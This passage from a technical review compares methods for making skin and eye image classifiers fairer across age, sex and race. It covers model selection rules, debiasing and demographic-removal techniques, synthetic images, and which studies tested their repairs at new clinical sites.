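Some of the improvement could also be chance. If Yang and colleagues trained as many eye models as chest X-ray models, the curve for age is based on 216 models (six methods, 12 settings and three starting points). Suppose each has a true FNR of 60% in young patients, and the test set has ten young patients with retinopathy. Each model then has a 1.2% chance of missing no more than two of them. If the models' errors were independent, two or three of the 216 would seem to have closed most of the gap by luck. The real number is probably lower because models tend to fail on the same patients, but a curve drawn through the best results will include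 any lucky ones.

### Does model selection explain the disagreement?

The rule for choosing a model clearly matters. Zong and colleagues compared three rules for models with standard training. The first is to pick the model with the best overall performance. The second is to consider only models in which no group could do better without another doing worse, and pick the one with the highest AUC for its worst-performing group. The third is to pick the model closest to an ideal one that has the best AUC achieved for each group.

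The worst-group rule ranked significantly better than the overall rule on worst-group AUC, with an average rank of about 1.5 compared with 2.5, and it didn't significantly lower overall AUC. None of the ten alternative training methods achieved this, and changing the rule takes almost no extra effort.

But the rule can't fully explain why the two teams disagree, because both teams favoured the worst-off group. Zong and colleagues used the worst-group rule to compare methods, and Yang and colleagues used worst-group AUC to choose settings. A more important difference is that Zong and colleagues picked one model per method, whereas the trade-off curves show the best of all the models.

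The measure of fairness probably matters at least as much. Zong and colleagues ranked methods by AUC, while Yang and colleagues measured error rates at a threshold. As with the two chest X-ray studies of erasure, a uniform shift in one group's scores can change its error rates without changing its AUC, so both teams could be right. A fair test would be to choose one model per method using validation images, then report every group's error rates on images not used for that choice.

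### Eye models that keep group information

Some of the most promising results for eye images come from methods that don't try to remove information about age or sex. Tan, Wei and colleagues (*Fairer AI in ophthalmology via implicit fairness learning*, 2024) trained a network to recognise 67 visible signs in the retina as well as 38 eye diseases. They reasoned that the link between signs and diseases depends little on who the patient is. Their main dataset has 16,530 ultra-widefield images, which show much more of the retina than ordinary fundus photographs.

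Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks diseased eyes above others, rose from 88.1% to 91.8% in women and from 86.8% to 90.8% in men. Averaged across diseases, the disparity between the sexes fell from 10.3% to 7.6%, and the disparity between age groups fell from 44.3% to 31.9% with the narrowest age bands.

The largest disparity between the sexes grew, though. For aneurysms, average precision rose from 79.9% to 87.8% in women but only from 42.8% to 44.0% in men. The new model is better for both sexes but less equal, so whether it is fairer for aneurysms depends on how fairness is defined. The ordinary model also didn't have the labels for the 67 signs, so the improvement may come mostly from those labels rather than from weaker reliance on age or sex.

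In *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models with a loss that penalises scoring a patient with the disease below one without it, and concentrated training on the worst-served group. To measure fairness, they calculated, for each group, the chance that a patient with the disease scores above a patient without it from any group, then subtracted the lowest figure from the highest.

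| Diagnosis | Attribute | Relative change in fairness gap | Relative change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | Age | −53.8% | +1.4% |
| Glaucoma | Sex | −35.7% | +0.7% |
| Glaucoma | Race | −43.9% | +0.3% |
| Late macular degeneration | Age | −25.2% | +0.02% |
| Late macular degeneration | Sex | +5.0% | +0.06% |

Fairness improved with no loss of AUC, but part of the original gap may have come from differences in prevalence. At the invented skin clinic, the AUC was 0.86 in both age groups, but this measure would give 0.83 for younger patients and 0.90 for older ones, only because older patients generally have higher scores. In the glaucoma data, 9.0% of images from people aged 60 and over show the disease, compared with 2.6% from younger people. A method that closes such a gap may make scores less accurate as probabilities, so calibration in each group is worth checking.

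### Eye models that remove it

The glaucoma model FairEnc, by Elhabebe and colleagues, combines adversarial removal with a penalty on any statistical link between image features and the patient's group. It learns from retinal images paired with doctors' notes, so the team also used a language model to remove demographic details from the notes or replace them with random ones.

On the American laser images, FairEnc improved both fairness and accuracy. Without further training on glaucoma labels, it had an AUC of 0.740, compared with 0.684 for CLIP, the general model the team started from. The AUC for the racial group with the lowest AUC rose from 0.670 to 0.734. The difference between racial groups in the share of patients flagged fell from 9.7 to 3.2 percentage points.

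On the Egyptian fundus photographs, FairEnc again had the smallest differences between the sexes and between age groups, although its training hadn't targeted age. But several rival models had a higher AUC, both overall and for the worst-off group, so they were fairer under max-min fairness. Flagging equal shares of young and old patients also isn't clearly better if glaucoma is more common in older patients.

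*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 3,300 maps of retinal nerve fibre thickness, which decreases in glaucoma. Its measure of unfairness is 0 when sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in every group. If sensitivity were equal but the false positive rate were 10% in one group and 20% in another, the measure would be 0.25.

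| Method | Unfairness, age | Unfairness, race | Unfairness, sex | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.402 | 0.398 | 0.261 | 0.845 |
| GroupDRO | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.271 | 0.834 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.370 | 0.304 | 0.195 | 0.837 |
| FaMI | 0.258 | 0.325 | 0.173 | 0.784 |
| The team's own method | 0.269 | 0.249 | 0.161 | 0.839 |

Adversarial removal improved fairness across race and sex with little loss in performance, but its improvement for age was within the variation between training runs. FaMI, which penalises the statistical link between features and group, narrowed the age gap more but lowered AUC by 0.061. The team's own method did best overall, without removing group information. It finds the groups with the most missed cases and false alarms and adjusts their scores to reduce those errors.

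These results suggest that information about age is harder to remove safely than information about race or sex, as expected if both age and glaucoma change the eye. For skin lesions, Raumanns and colleagues found that adversarial training barely reduced the sex gap in models trained mostly on men.

### Synthetic images and hidden groups

If a gap comes from having too few patients in one group, removing group information won't add the missing examples. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on photographs of 27 skin conditions. They used it to generate equal numbers of images for each group while keeping the original mix of diagnoses, then trained classifiers on the real and synthetic images together.

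The labelled training cases came from California and Hawaii, and the harder external test used 6,639 Australian images, mostly of high-risk conditions. In one experiment, the team limited the less common sex to at most 100 training images. Adding synthetic images then improved sensitivity for high-risk conditions by 27.3% on American images and 63.5% on Australian ones, and made the sex gap on the Australian images 7.5 times smaller. Repeating real images of the less common sex narrowed the gap only slightly.

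This is the best evidence that a repair for skin images can work in another country, but it isn't quite an external test because the image generator had also learned from unlabelled images in the Australian and Colombian test collections. The largest gains came from a training set that the researchers had deliberately made very unbalanced. Dermatologists considered only half of the 488 synthetic images they reviewed good enough for a diagnosis, although they diagnosed those about as accurately as real photographs.

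In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ignore recorded age and sex during training. They cluster images by appearance and use methods such as GroupDRO's worst-group objective to equalise performance across the clusters. They split HAM10000 into seven clusters. One had no malignant lesions, while another was 66% malignant, with 70% of its images from men and 76% from people over 60.

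Tests of the approach used two skin datasets and one mammogram dataset. With FairDi, the best of the methods, training on clusters instead of recorded groups reduced the average AUC gap from 0.082 to 0.067 and raised the average worst-group AUC from 0.851 to 0.869. But with FaMI, the gap grew from 0.095 to 0.106.

Masroor and colleagues prove that the average loss in any demographic group can't exceed the loss in the worst cluster if each demographic group consists of whole clusters. Their own data don't meet this condition, since every cluster in HAM10000 contains both men and women. Their argument therefore depends on the experiments, which used only a tenth of HAM10000 for testing, leaving few cancers in some age groups.

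### The case against removal

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that removing group information from a model is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it fair. If a model's features contain no information about group, the model must flag the same share of each group. At the invented skin clinic, 160 of the 400 younger patients and 240 of the 400 older ones have cancer. A model that flags 200 patients in each group will raise at least 40 false alarms among the younger patients and miss at least 40 cancers among the older ones, however clear the images are.

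Developers can avoid this problem by removing group information separately among patients with and without the disease, as CDANN does. The model can then flag more older patients. But Petersen and colleagues point out that ill patients in different groups may differ in severity. Removing group information can then also remove information about the disease. Suppose again that most young patients with retinopathy have mild disease and most older ones have later-stage disease. To make the two groups' features match, the model must either treat many mild cases in young patients like later-stage cases in older ones, or stop distinguishing the stages.

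Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, give a more general proof that removing group information can't be both effective and harmless when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. They call removal effective if it takes out group information that a standard model would have encoded, and harmless if the remaining features predict the diagnosis as well as the whole image does. They assume that a standard model encodes group information only when it helps predict the training labels. That information then also helps on test data from the same distribution, so removing it must discard something useful for predicting the diagnosis. Jones and colleagues think this explains the null result in MEDFAIR.

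The proof assumes unlimited training data, but a model trained on a few dozen young patients may learn links that exist only by chance. Real networks also encode group information they don't need. Finally, the proof is about how well features predict the label, so it doesn't rule out a smaller gap in error rates, which is what Yang and colleagues measured.

### The reply from those who favour removal

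The same argument gives a reason to remove group information when conditions change. If group and diagnosis are linked in the training data but not at the new clinic, a model that uses the link will make errors there. Yang and colleagues make this point about race, and choosing the chest X-ray models that encoded the least group information gave them smaller gaps between groups at new hospitals. *Drop the shortcuts*, which judging by its title tests the idea directly, reports that image augmentation (random changes to the training images) makes race and other demographics harder to detect and improves fairness.

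Both sides allow exceptions. Yang and colleagues say that where sex directly affects a disease, a model's reliance on sex should match its true effect. Petersen and colleagues accept that mildly penalizing a model for encoding group information may help if some of that information remains. They also see a use for removing it when a new site has no diagnostic labels.

The remaining dispute is mostly about which links between patient group and disease will hold at a new clinic. Retinopathy is likely to become more common with years of diabetes everywhere, so removing all information about age seems unwise. Removing information about skin tone is easier to defend when skin tone and cancer are linked because one clinic biopsied different kinds of lesion in patients with different skin tones, since that link may well disappear elsewhere.

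### Which repairs have faced a new site

Only tests at new sites can settle that question, and few of these studies ran one on skin or eye images:

| Study | Skin or eye task | Removes group information | Fairness test on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | Skin cancer, glaucoma, macular degeneration | Some methods | Only for chest X-rays and brain scans |
| Yang and colleagues | Skin lesions, retinopathy | Some methods | Only for chest X-rays |
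| Tan and colleagues | 38 eye diseases | No | None |
| Lin and colleagues | Glaucoma, macular degeneration | No | None |
| Kurian and colleagues | Glaucoma | Some methods | None |
| Elhabebe and colleagues | Glaucoma | Yes | Egypt, with a new final layer |
| Ktena and colleagues | 27 skin conditions | No | Australia and Colombia, after seeing unlabelled images from both |
| Masroor and colleagues | Skin cancer | Some methods | None |

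Where Zong and colleagues tested on a second dataset, some methods that had ranked above standard training on the original dataset ranked below it on the second. Alloula and colleagues tested within a single study, UK Biobank, and found that giving each age group its own final layer helped the worst-off group more than removing age information did.
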